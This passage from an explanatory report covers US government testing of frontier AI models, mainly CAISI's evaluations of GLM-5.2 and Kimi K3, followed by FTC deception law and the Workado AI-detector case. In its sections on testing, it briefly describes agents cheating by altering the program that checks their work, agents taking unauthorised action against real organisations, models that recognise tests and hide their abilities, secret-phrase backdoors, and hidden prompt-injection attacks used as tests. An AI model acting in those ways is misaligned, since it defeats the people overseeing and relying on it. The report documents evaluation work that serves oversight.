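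NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes testers' access to models in general terms. Developers frequently provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards. If a tester asks an ordinary model how to make a nerve agent and it refuses, the tester learns that the safeguard worked once, but not what the model would have answered without it. Testing a version without safeguards shows what someone might get by bypassing them. Specialists from other agencies can join the evaluations through the TRAINS Taskforce, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. This work is separate from the NSA's classified benchmark.

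The government has not published the agreements, so outsiders do not know how much notice CAISI gets before a release, how long it may keep a model, or who approves a public report. The published descriptions don't mention a minimum term or a penalty for leaving. The Congressional Research Service notes that the first two agreements did not provide for public transparency about testing. Federal law makes it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets without authorization, and the Freedom of Information Act exempts confidential business information, so developers have considerable protection even without a confidentiality clause.

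The agreements are voluntary, so a company could presumably stop providing models without breaking any law. But it might hesitate, because CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which imposed export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026. CAISI did not need the department's power over exports to get the first agreements, but that power may now help keep companies in them.

In *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, Loesel (2026) thinks such agreements are enough. He writes for the James Madison Institute, a free-market research group, and warns that an official who can block a release can demand political concessions in return for approval. He would have developers share a model with CAISI a few weeks before release if it has substantially new abilities, which would need no new law. This avoids the danger he describes as long as CAISI can only advise. However, it does not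 cover developers that have not signed an agreement, and Meta was not one of the five companies that did. CAISI also cannot stop a signatory from releasing a model that CAISI considers dangerous.

### Whether industry writes its own tests

The developers that CAISI tests also help shape its methods. The draft of AI 800-2 drew on CAISI's experience working with leading American AI organisations, and outsiders cannot easily compare the companies' comments with the changes staff make. NIST also runs a consortium with outside members, whose six task groups work on different parts of AI measurement.

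Industry also writes some of the tests. In October 2026 Scale AI, which sells data and testing services to AI developers, published DualChem, the first benchmark from its partnership with CAISI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that DualChem should help agencies judge the risks of using models in chemistry. Meta bought a 49 per cent stake in Scale in 2025. There is no evidence that this affected DualChem, but an agency would normally want to know that a frontier developer part-owned the company that wrote the test.

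The main defence of involving developers is that outsiders don't know enough to design good tests alone. A university team may suspect that a model saw a benchmark's questions during training, but only the developer can search the training data. Its staff also know which instructions and tools bring out a model's full abilities. A test written without that knowledge could miss a real danger or demand something technically impossible. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, which suggests that it wants more than a weak tester, though it may also hope that a strong federal centre will make state rules seem unnecessary.

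This argument justifies giving developers a hearing and requiring information from them, but not letting them decide what counts as adequate. Carmakers know their cars better than any official does, but as ABC News notes, a federal agency still runs crash tests, publishes the data and sets safety standards. Congress gave that agency legal powers that CAISI lacks, so CAISI depends much more on the goodwill of the companies it tests.

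Developers know the most about a model's training and tools, but that knowledge matters more for some testing methods than for others. Statisticians can judge an error calculation without seeing the model's weights. Medical researchers have long compared groups of people with and without a treatment, which is how an uplift study works. NIST can rely on these experts for much of its guidance. It can also keep test questions secret from everyone it tests. In July 2026 it began a programme that evaluates models on data they have not seen, starting with models that handle images as well as text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

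Unlike the NSA's classified benchmark, CAISI's drafts are public, so anyone can check them for errors. CAISI could make industry's influence easier to judge by publishing the comments on AI 800-2 with the final text, as agencies routinely do when they write regulations. Companies could still submit trade secrets separately.

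## How the government tests a frontier model

One of CAISI's most detailed published assessments is of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the tasks, settings and margins of error, so readers can follow the whole test.

CAISI also tests American models, often before release, but it publishes much less about them. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to Signal and Syntax's *NIST expands CAISI agreements for pre-deployment frontier AI testing* (2026), and only a handful are public, most of them on Chinese models.

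### Choosing the abilities and the tasks

CAISI used separate tasks to test how capable GLM-5.2 was overall, how well it could attack software, whether an outsider could take control of it while it worked as an agent, and whether it refused dangerous requests.

The main test for attacks on software was ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a flawed copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and must build the most powerful attack it can from the flaw. It earns credit in steps, from crashing the program up to running any code the attacker chooses. CAISI added puzzles from CTF-Archive, its own collection of 285 "capture the flag" challenges, a standard exercise in hacking contests.

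CAISI also wrote a programming test, PortBench, and kept it private. The model has to rewrite a working program in another programming language, and CAISI checks the new version against hidden test cases.

To test for hijacking, CAISI put the model in a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents, and hid an attacker's instructions among them. None of 31 publicly known attacks worked on GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system that searches for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks longer than the other open-weight models, but not as long as the American models.

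### Drawing out a model's best performance

A model can score badly because its testers set it up badly. CAISI therefore downloaded GLM-5.2's weights, ran the model on its own servers with Z.ai's recommended settings, and checked that it could reproduce Z.ai's scores on two benchmarks. For mathematics questions, CAISI also used Z.ai's prompt, an instruction to give an explanation, an answer and a level of confidence. Without the prompt, scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower, a larger difference than the gap between GLM-5.2 and the best American model on any of the three mathematics benchmarks.

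For tasks that need many steps, CAISI gave the models similar software tools and a fixed budget. On ExploitBench, each model could send up to 300 messages per task.

CAISI switched off the American models' outer safeguards, such as classifiers, so that refusals would not lower their scores. It left in place the refusals that developers had trained into the models.

For its safeguard tests, CAISI switched the outer safeguards back on. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but it refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve building a working attack with no stated malicious motive. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can remove its refusals, so CAISI treats these results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

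### From scores to a comparison

These are some of CAISI's results, in per cent, with standard errors:

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (attacks on V8) | 21.4 ± 0.9 | 40.7 ± 1.1 | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 57.2 ± 1.1 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 70.5 ± 2.7 | 48.4 ± 3.0 | 65.6 ± 2.8 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs) | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 78.0 ± 2.6 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 80.1 ± 2.5 |
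| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 91.4 ± 2.0 | 95.5 ± 1.5 | 90.9 ± 2.0 | 92.9 ± 1.8 |

The four models score almost the same on the science questions because they all answer nearly every one correctly. Their scores differ clearly only on the harder tests, where Mythos Preview leads on ExploitBench and GPT-5.5 leads on the puzzles.

To combine the benchmarks, CAISI uses item response theory, a method from school examinations. Like the formula in AI 800-3, it estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty from which models solved which tasks. On the scale CAISI uses, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten:

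odds ratio = 10^((ability of model A − ability of model B) ÷ 400)

In April, CAISI (2026) evaluated another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and scored it at 800 points, compared with 1260 for GPT-5.5. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5 has about 14 times DeepSeek's odds of solving a given task. The formula implies that GPT-5.5 would solve about 93 per cent of the tasks that DeepSeek has an even chance of solving.

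A model that excels at mathematics and fails at hacking can get the same overall ability score as one that does the reverse, so CAISI calculated a separate score for cyber tasks. It judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, but similar in cyber capability to Claude Opus 4.6, which was only four months older. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested the model separately on a narrower set of cyber tasks and also found it about equal to Opus 4.6, which makes CAISI's estimate more credible.

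CAISI's report compares the developer's claims with its own results. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found that the model scored significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on a programming benchmark that CAISI had written.

### A joint test with the United Kingdom

The American and British institutes have tested models together since 2024, when they examined OpenAI's o1 before its release. In July 2026 they tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot released the model on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The institutes published their results on 23 July, when Moonshot could still, in principle, have changed its plans.

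The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a narrower range of tests than the GLM-5.2 report. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench. It did not achieve arbitrary code execution, the most serious result, on any of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models achieved it on 20 on average.

The second test was a "cyber range" called The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and must complete a chain of 32 steps to finish the attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the most capable American models step 28.5.

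Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, and the best two models completed it six and seven times. Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate, since a model that succeeds once in ten could have a true rate from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. The average number of steps completed is better evidence because it includes progress made in failed attempts.

The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if directed to and given initial access. They cautioned against drawing broader conclusions because nobody defends the simulated network, the model faces no penalty for setting off an alarm, and the designers built in a working attack route.

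### Whether a score clears a threshold

Executive Order 14409 uses a test score to decide whether the government should review a model, so the margin of error matters more than it does in a ranking. The NSA's threshold is classified, but a hypothetical one shows how the margin of error complicates that decision.

Suppose officials want to review any model that can solve at least 55 per cent of a certain kind of hacking task. They give a model 100 tasks and it solves 60. The standard error is

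√(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.049, or 4.9 percentage points.

The 95 per cent confidence interval (1.96 standard errors either side) runs from about 50 to 70 per cent, which includes the threshold of 55 per cent. The model may well be above the threshold, but the test has not shown that it is.

To narrow the interval to three points either side, officials would need

1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 0.03² ≈ 1,024 tasks.

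If the model still solved 60 per cent of the tasks, the interval would run from 57 to 63 and the question would be settled. Settling it for a model that scored 56 per cent would be much harder, because the margin of error would have to be less than one point, which takes about 9,500 tasks.

Few dangerous abilities have close to 1,000 good tasks to test them. With 41 pass-or-fail tasks, the number of flaws in ExploitBench, a score of 60 per cent would have a confidence interval from about 45 to 75. Officials therefore need a rule for unclear results, which the order does not specify. They could review a model unless its whole interval lies below the threshold, or only if its whole interval lies above it. The model that solved 60 of 100 tasks would be reviewed under the first rule but not the second. The first rule is safer for a dangerous ability, though it would also lead to reviews of more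 harmless models.

Testers can reduce the margin of error by rerunning the same tasks, but only for accuracy on those tasks. According to Executive Gov, NIST notes that accuracy on similar tasks may differ. GLM-5.2's margin of 0.9 points on ExploitBench probably applies only to the 41 flaws in the test. All 41 come from one component of one browser, so the margin is little help in predicting how the model would do against flaws in other software.

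The margin also doesn't cover differences in how testers run a benchmark. GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent on ExploitBench in the joint report, compared with 21.4 per cent in CAISI's report two weeks earlier. The gap is more than twice the standard error, so a difference in set-up, as well as chance, may have affected the score.

UK AISI has released a free tool, optstop, that stops a test once the estimate is precise enough, so testers can use their limited computing power on tests whose results are still uncertain.

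### What weakens a result

If a model's training data included a benchmark's tasks, or discussions of the answers, the model can score well through memorization. When CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's own selection of benchmarks, which included tasks that had never been public, it looked about eight months behind. Leaked tasks are one possible explanation for the gap.

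The two programming tests give the clearest comparison. SWE-Bench Verified is public and PortBench is not:

| Model | SWE-Bench Verified | PortBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 60% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73% | 41% |

The Chinese models' scores fall much further than GPT-5.5's on the private test, as we would expect if the public tasks had leaked. But the score of OpenAI's small model, GPT-5.4 mini, falls just as far, so PortBench may simply be a harder test on which weaker models fall behind, wherever they come from. The table is a good reason to prefer private tasks, but it doesn't prove that a Chinese developer trained on public ones. NIST also has a programme of tests on unseen data, starting with images from quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology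 Evaluation Program* (2026).

A model's score will be too high if the test tasks have leaked, or too low if the testers put too little effort into drawing out its abilities. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its instructions, tools and token budget. A fixed token budget is fair for ranking models but less suitable for finding out what a model could do for a foreign intelligence service, which could let it work for much longer and would remove its refusals first.

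An agent can also get a high score by cheating. It may look up answers online or alter the program that checks its work, and the scoring software will record a success. Testers catch some of this by reading transcripts and prevent more of it by cutting off internet access, which also protects outsiders. During a routine cyber test, UK AISI found that agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

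A sealed-off test looks less like ordinary work, which may help a model recognise it. A model that recognises the test could then behave better than usual, or hide an ability that would bring it under review. Nexairi Mentis summarises a UK AISI study from April 2026 in which four models could not reliably tell the test scenarios from real use. That is reassuring about those four models, but it is harder to rule out that a model recognises a test and does not mention it.

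A valid result can also go out of date within weeks. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, less than a month after CAISI published its report on GLM-5.2. The new model has the same 700-billion-parameter base as the old one, and the company attributes all of the improvement to further training, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as GLM-5.2 at writing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). If an American developer further trained a model that had fallen just short of the NSA's threshold, the earlier result would not show whether the new version was still below it.

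### Ten million dollars and thirty days

ABC News reported in November 2026 that CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, UK AISI. That implies roughly $80 million a year for UK AISI. CAISI's budget comes to about $820,000 over the 30 days that the order allows for reviewing a covered model, and that money must also cover guidance, standards work and every other evaluation. UK AISI's budget for the same period would be about $6.6 million.

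ABC News describes CAISI as tiny and reports that staff have left, but does not give a headcount. If a specialist costs $250,000 a year in pay and overheads, CAISI's whole budget would pay for 40 specialists and leave nothing for computing. CAISI also competes for specialists with the companies whose models it tests.

Time is less of an obstacle for a single model. CAISI finished its GLM-5.2 assessment 22 days after the model's release, and the Kimi K3 results took seven days. A 30-day review could therefore include a full set of automated benchmarks and leave about a week to discuss the findings with the developer. The schedule would be tight if the developer had to build a new safeguard and the testers had to check it. An uplift study would probably not fit, since researchers have to recruit and train novices, then wait for them to finish. Two or three covered models arriving in the same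 month would strain even the automated testing.

These figures are for CAISI, but the order assigns the classified benchmark to the NSA and other agencies, whose spending on it is not public. CAISI's experience is still the best available guide to how long the work takes.

### Disputes over the published comparisons

CAISI began comparing Chinese and American models in September 2025. It tested three DeepSeek models against three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks, and the American models did better on almost all of them, according to GovConExec. The best American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. In NIST's announcement, Commerce Secretary Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

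That language leaves CAISI open to the objection that it is a promoter as well as a tester, since it chooses the benchmarks and is also assigned to encourage other countries to adopt American AI. In its DeepSeek V4 report, CAISI says it committed to its set of benchmarks in advance and did not pick them for their results. An advance commitment rules out choosing benchmarks to fit the results, but the original selection could still be slanted. Outsiders also cannot inspect a private test such as PortBench, though CAISI has promised a detailed description of it.

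The reports also include findings that favor Chinese models. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper to use than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks, and that GLM-5.2 was moderately resistant to publicly known methods of bypassing safeguards. Together with the British result on GLM-5.2, these findings suggest that the measurements are more reliable than the press releases.

Switching off the American models' safeguards is right for comparing what the models can do, but it overstates how far ahead an ordinary American user is, because the public versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 block some of the same work. A criminal choosing a tool would care about what each model will actually do, and GLM-5.2 never refused to build an attack.

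Other critics want CAISI to publish more. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the *Wall Street Journal* reported in June 2026 that officials, including the National Cyber Director, had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the administration carried out the new order. In a reply published by his office later that month, Senator Budd argued that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. ABC News overstated the change when it wrote in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. The GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 reports both appeared in July, and NIST's list of the centre's publications includes a later item on GLM-5.3. The last report on that list devoted to an American model is the joint test of o1, from December 2024. UK AISI, by contrast, has published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which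 draws together two years of its tests of leading models.

Members of Congress have also worried that the tests make Chinese models look safer than they are. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that these models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations do not detect. For example, a backdoor that responds only to a secret phrase would not change any score in the GLM-5.2 report. CAISI's duties include looking for backdoors, but that report covers only capabilities, resistance to hijacking and safeguards.

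## How the Federal Trade Commission proves an AI claim deceptive

When CAISI measured GLM-5.2's coding ability as lower than Z.ai had claimed, it could only publish the result. The FTC can bring a case against a company that makes a misleading claim about its product. It does so under Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". The section does not mention AI, but it applies to chatbots as it does to other products. *Title 15* of the U.S. Code extends the ban to foreign commerce that is likely to cause foreseeable injury in the United States, so a Chinese developer is not automatically out of reach. Congress has set that extension to expire in September 2027.

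### The three elements of deception

The FTC (1983) explained its test in a letter to Congress known as the Policy Statement on Deception. Two commissioners dissented, and the statement is not a regulation, but the FTC still uses it and courts have cited it with approval. The FTC must show that:

1. a company made a representation, left something out or followed a practice that is likely to mislead;
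2. it would mislead a consumer who was acting reasonably in the circumstances; and
3. it was material, meaning that it was likely to affect the consumer's choice or conduct regarding the product.

The test for deception is whether a claim is likely to mislead, so the FTC does not have to find a customer who was fooled. It also does not have to prove actual injury or intent to deceive, according to a legal outline from the advertisers' association ANA (2025). A start-up that believes its own exaggerated advertising can therefore still break the law.

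The FTC's lawyers first determine what an advertisement claims. An express claim, such as "98 per cent accurate", is stated directly. An implied claim comes from the advertisement's overall impression, which can be false even if every statement is true. Kraft, for example, truthfully advertised that each of its cheese slices was made from five ounces of milk. The FTC found that the advertisements implied a slice had as much calcium as the milk, which was false because processing removed some of the calcium. A federal appeals court upheld the finding in 1992, although the FTC had relied on its own reading of the advertisements rather than a consumer survey. When the implication is less obvious, the FTC may need a survey or other outside evidence.

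An omission counts as deceptive when the rest of the advertisement would mislead people without the missing fact. For example, a company that advertises its medical chatbot's high test score may have to disclose that the test contained only multiple-choice questions, but it does not have to disclose everything a buyer might like to know. Fine print may not be enough to correct a false headline, because many reasonable people read only the headline.

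The FTC judges reasonableness from the point of view of the people an advertisement is aimed at, so it would read a claim to doctors differently from one to children. A company is not liable for every foolish misreading. In a 1963 case, the FTC gave the example of someone who thinks all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. It also generally ignores puffery, boasting that ordinary buyers do not take seriously.

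Materiality is usually the easiest element to prove. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, because a company is unlikely to pay to advertise something its customers don't care about. It normally presumes the same of information about a product's safety, cost or effectiveness.

### Evidence must come before the claim

Under the FTC's substantiation rule, a company that states a fact about its product also implies that it has a reasonable basis for the statement. The FTC developed the rule in a 1972 case about a Pfizer sunburn remedy and restated it as policy in 1984. The FTC can win without proving a claim false if it shows that the company lacked adequate evidence when it made the claim, even if a later test supports the claim.

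The amount of evidence a company needs depends partly on its advertisement. A company that writes "tests prove" must have tests that prove the claim. Otherwise, the FTC considers what experts in the field would think reasonable, the type of product and claim, the benefit if the claim is true, the harm if it is false, and the cost of getting evidence. For many AI products, cost is a weak excuse for lacking evidence. A drug company may spend years on a clinical trial, but a company that sells a text classifier can test it on a few thousand samples in an afternoon.

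### Workado's 98 per cent

Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale, sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. The tool marked each sentence of a pasted passage red, orange or green according to how robotic it seemed. From September 2023 to August 2024, unlimited use cost $49 a month. Workado advertised that the tool could identify text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard with 98.3 per cent accuracy, and that it was trained on blog posts, essays and Wikipedia entries.

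In its complaint, the FTC alleged that Workado had not built or trained the model behind the tool. Students in Norway had made it for an undergraduate thesis and published it on Hugging Face. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. The training data included no blog posts, Wikipedia entries or text from other chatbots. Workado took its accuracy figure from the students' published results on academic text and did not test the tool on marketing copy, which was most of what its customers submitted.

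The students had also published results for non-academic text, on which the model caught only 53.2 per cent of the AI-written passages. Its best accuracy on a mixture of human and AI writing was 74.5 per cent. The FTC confused the two measures in its press release, which gave 53 per cent as the accuracy on general-purpose content and quoted an official saying that the tool "did no better than a coin toss".

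That comparison is probably unfair to the students. Suppose half the test passages were human-written and both figures came from the same test. The overall accuracy would then be the average of the model's success rates on human and AI writing, and its success rate on human writing would be

2 × 74.5 − 53.2 = 95.8 per cent.

This model would wrongly flag about 4 per cent of human writing as AI-generated, compared with half for a coin flip, and its main fault would be missing AI text. None of these figures comes close to supporting a claim of 98.3 per cent accuracy.

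The case fits the three elements well. The accuracy figure was an express representation. Workado also implied that the figure applied to everyday writing by placing it beside the reference to blog posts and Wikipedia, and it did not disclose that the figure came from research abstracts. The marketers, students and other writers who used the tool had no reason to suspect this. A precise percentage is also hard to dismiss as puffery, unlike Workado's boast that its checker was "one of the most trusted in the industry", which the FTC quoted but did not charge. The claim was material because accuracy is the main thing people want from a detector.

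Workado's best defence might have come from the 1983 statement, in which the FTC promised to think carefully before bringing a case over a cheap, frequently bought product that customers can easily judge for themselves, because a seller who depends on repeat business has little reason to lie. Workado offered a limited free version, and a marketer who tried it on ten passages written with ChatGPT would, on average, have seen it miss about five. However, an editor checking a stranger's article would not have known whether the tool was right, and $49 a month is not cheap.

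The FTC charged that Workado's accuracy claim was "false or misleading, or was not substantiated", so either ground would have been enough. It did not bring a separate charge over the claim about training data. Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and no judge ruled on them.

### What would have saved the claim

The FTC's *Decision and Order* (2025) requires Workado to have "competent and reliable evidence" for any future claim about how well its products detect AI content. The evidence must come from objective work by qualified people, using methods their profession accepts as accurate. The order's list of test records that Workado must keep is also a useful guide to sound testing. It covers where the test data came from, how the company kept it separate from the training data, why it suits the product's expected uses, and how many errors of each kind the product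 made.

To support its original claim, Workado would have needed to try the tool on marketing copy, blog posts and essays, some written by people and some by each chatbot it had named. The error formula for benchmark scores gives an idea of the scale. To measure an accuracy of 98.3 per cent to within one point either side, with 95 per cent confidence, a tester needs

1.96² × 0.983 × 0.017 ÷ 0.01² ≈ 642 passages.

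The FTC does not set a required number of test passages. A careful tester would want several hundred of each kind, since good results on essays could hide bad ones on advertisements. A small company could still have afforded the test. If it had shown 75 per cent accuracy, Workado could have advertised that figure.

Alternatively, Workado could have narrowed the claim to fit its evidence. "98.3 per cent accurate on research abstracts written by ChatGPT" would have matched the students' results, but few marketers would have paid for a tool with such a limited use.

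Even a good test would have supported the claim only for a time. The order requires Workado to have adequate and timely evidence each time it repeats a claim. A detector's accuracy on text written by GPT-4 is weak evidence of its accuracy on text written by GPT-4's successors, so a company that sells a detector has to keep testing it.

### What the order requires

The order took effect in August 2025 and normally lasts 20 years. Workado must keep its test records, including results that cast doubt on its claims, and email its subscribers about the settlement. It must file sworn compliance reports, and FTC staff may pose as customers to check on it. The order covers only products that detect AI content, so an unsupported claim about Workado's writing software could violate Section 5 but would not violate the order.

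Workado paid no money under the order. Its customers receive an email but no refund, though one who subscribed for the full year would have spent nearly $600.

The public also gets less information than the FTC first described. *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), the FTC's public summary of the proposed settlement, said Workado would have to post a description of its evidence online within a day of making a claim. The final order contains no such requirement, although one of its definitions still refers to a provision on a "public statement". Customers do not have the FTC's power to demand the evidence.

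Two advocacy groups asked the FTC for independent testing of Workado's detector. One of them, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, also asked the FTC to call the company's conduct unfair (EPIC, 2025). The FTC rejected both requests, replying that evidence for a claim may include independent testing and that the order already dealt adequately with the alleged deception.

### The separate test for unfairness

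A practice can be unfair even if nobody has made a false statement. Congress codified the test for unfairness in 1994 at 15 U.S.C. 45(n). The FTC must show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. The FTC may consider public policy as evidence, but not as its main reason for finding a practice unfair.

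An unfairness charge against Workado might have drawn attention to people who never saw its advertisements. The FTC mentioned in its complaint that a detector can cause a student to be wrongly accused of cheating. The student did not choose the tool and could not easily have avoided the harm. But the FTC would have needed evidence that such accusations had occurred, or were likely to, on a substantial scale. If the model really flagged only about 4 per cent of human writing, harm on that scale would have been harder to prove than a false percentage in an advertisement. The FTC would also have had to weigh the harm against the tool's benefits, which it does not have to do in a deception case.

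### From investigation to order

According to the FTC's overview of its powers (2025), staff in the Bureau of Consumer Protection usually investigate in private. They can issue a civil investigative demand, which requires a company to hand over documents and objects, testify or answer questions in writing. For an AI product, staff would naturally ask for the test results behind an advertised score and the emails in which employees discussed them. The company can ask the Commission to narrow or cancel the demand. If it still refuses, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand.

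If staff think the company broke the law, they draft a complaint and recommend it to the commissioners. The Commission can issue a complaint when it has "reason to believe" that someone has broken the law and that a case would be in the public interest. This is a much lower standard than proof. In Workado's case, staff sent the company the draft and negotiated a settlement before the commissioners voted. All three sitting commissioners voted in April 2025 to accept the settlement, and the public had until 2 June to comment. The FTC received two comments and gave its final approval by another 3–0 vote.

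A company that contests the Commission's complaint goes before an administrative law judge, who works within the agency. The judge holds a trial and issues an initial decision, which either side can appeal to the commissioners. Because the Commission decides appeals in cases it chose to bring, a company may reasonably doubt that the commissioners will be impartial. The company can then go to a federal appeals court, but that court must accept the Commission's findings of fact if evidence supports them.

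The FTC can also sue in federal district court under section 13(b) of the Act instead of using its own administrative process. The judge can order a company to stop a practice, temporarily or permanently.

### Why a first offence usually costs little

Until 2021, the FTC regularly used section 13(b) to recover money as well. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, a case about payday lenders that had misled borrowers about the cost of their loans. A district court had ordered the defendants to pay $1.27 billion, but the Supreme Court held unanimously that section 13(b) authorises injunctions, not restitution or the surrender of profits.

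The FTC can still seek refunds under section 19, but that takes longer. Unless the company broke a specific rule, the FTC must first complete an administrative case and then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was "dishonest or fraudulent". Had the FTC tried this against Workado, it could have pointed out that the students' poor results on ordinary writing were public. Workado could have replied that it had repeated a real figure from the same research. Companies sometimes agree to refunds in a settlement, but they have less reason to now that the FTC cannot ask a district court for the money directly.

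Civil penalties, which go to the government and not to customers, are also unavailable for most first offences.

| What the company did | Civil penalty | Refunds ordered by a court |
|---|---|---|
| Broke Section 5 for the first time | No | Only after an administrative case, and with proof that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent |
| Broke a final FTC order, including a consent order | Yes | Possibly, as "further equitable relief" |
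| Broke an FTC rule on unfair or deceptive practices | Yes, if it knew or should have known that the rule forbade its conduct | Yes, even if it did not know |
| Did something the FTC had ruled unlawful in a contested case against another company | Yes, if it actually knew the conduct was unlawful | As for a first breach of Section 5 |

The last row does not apply to consent orders, so the FTC cannot send the Workado settlement to other sellers of AI detectors and then seek penalties from those that make similar claims. Winning a contested case would have given the FTC that power, but litigation would have taken more time and money, and the agency might have lost.

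The maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation, according to eCFR's *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (2025). It normally rises with inflation each January, but it did not in 2026 because the autumn 2025 government shutdown kept officials from producing the October consumer price figure that the formula uses. In *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, OMB Director Vought (2026) told agencies to keep the 2025 amounts.

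Suppose Workado put another unsupported accuracy claim on its website and left it there for 30 days. The law counts each day of a continuing failure to obey an order as a separate offence, so the maximum would be

30 × $53,088 = $1,592,640.

If Workado emailed the claim to 1,000 people instead, and a court counted each email as a violation, the maximum penalty would be about $53 million. Courts can set far lower amounts. In 1981 a federal appeals court upheld a ruling that Reader's Digest had broken a consent order nearly 18 million times, once for each item it mailed. The penalty was $1.75 million, or about ten cents per item.

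A fair argument for sparing first offenders is that Section 5 is so broad that a company may not know in advance that its conduct is illegal, whereas an order or a rule gives clear notice. The argument is much weaker for a company that invents a test score. The FTC could close part of the gap by writing a rule on claims about AI performance, but it would first need reason to believe that the deception was widespread, and would then have to offer hearings with limited cross-examination. National Law Review's *How the FTC Calculates Monetary Civil Penalties for Rule Violations* (2026) lists existing rules on telemarketing, customer reviews and "Made in USA" labels, among others. The rule on reviews could apply to an AI company that posted fake ones, but none of the listed rules covers the accuracy of AI products.

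### Information orders and companion chatbots

The FTC can also question companies without accusing them of anything. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it order a company to file a special report answering specific questions about its business, practices and management, and it can use these orders for broad studies with no particular enforcement case in mind. Unlike the survey power in the Defense Production Act, section 6(b) has no expiry date and no link to national defence.

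A company can ask the Commission to narrow or withdraw the order. If it ignores the order, the FTC sends a notice of default, and after 30 days the company owes a penalty of up to $698 a day, or $254,770 for a full year. That is a very small sum for a large developer. A court order to comply is a more serious threat, because defying it is contempt.

On 11 September 2025 the FTC began a study of chatbots that act as companions by sending section 6(b) orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC was concerned that chatbots can imitate human feelings and that children and teenagers may come to trust them as friends. It asked how the companies test for harm to young users before and after release, enforce age limits, design and approve characters, make money from engagement, and use what people tell their chatbots. It also asked what they disclose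 to users and parents about the risks.

An agency generally needs OMB approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act to put the same questions to ten or more companies, and getting it can take months. The FTC avoided that delay by sending only seven orders, but the makers of smaller companion apps, which may have fewer safeguards, did not have to answer.

The FTC may publish what it learns when that serves the public interest, but it does not have to. Its studies can also be slow. It ordered social media and video companies to explain their use of personal data in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. A chatbot study that took as long would end in mid-2029, long after the products it described were out of date. But a study of partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies took only a year.

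Questions can change a company's behaviour before any report appears. In October 2025, Character Technologies announced that it would bar people under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters, citing questions from regulators among its reasons. Parents were also suing the company over harm to their children, so the FTC's order was probably only part of the cause.

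## The FTC's AI cases since 2024 and its changes of policy

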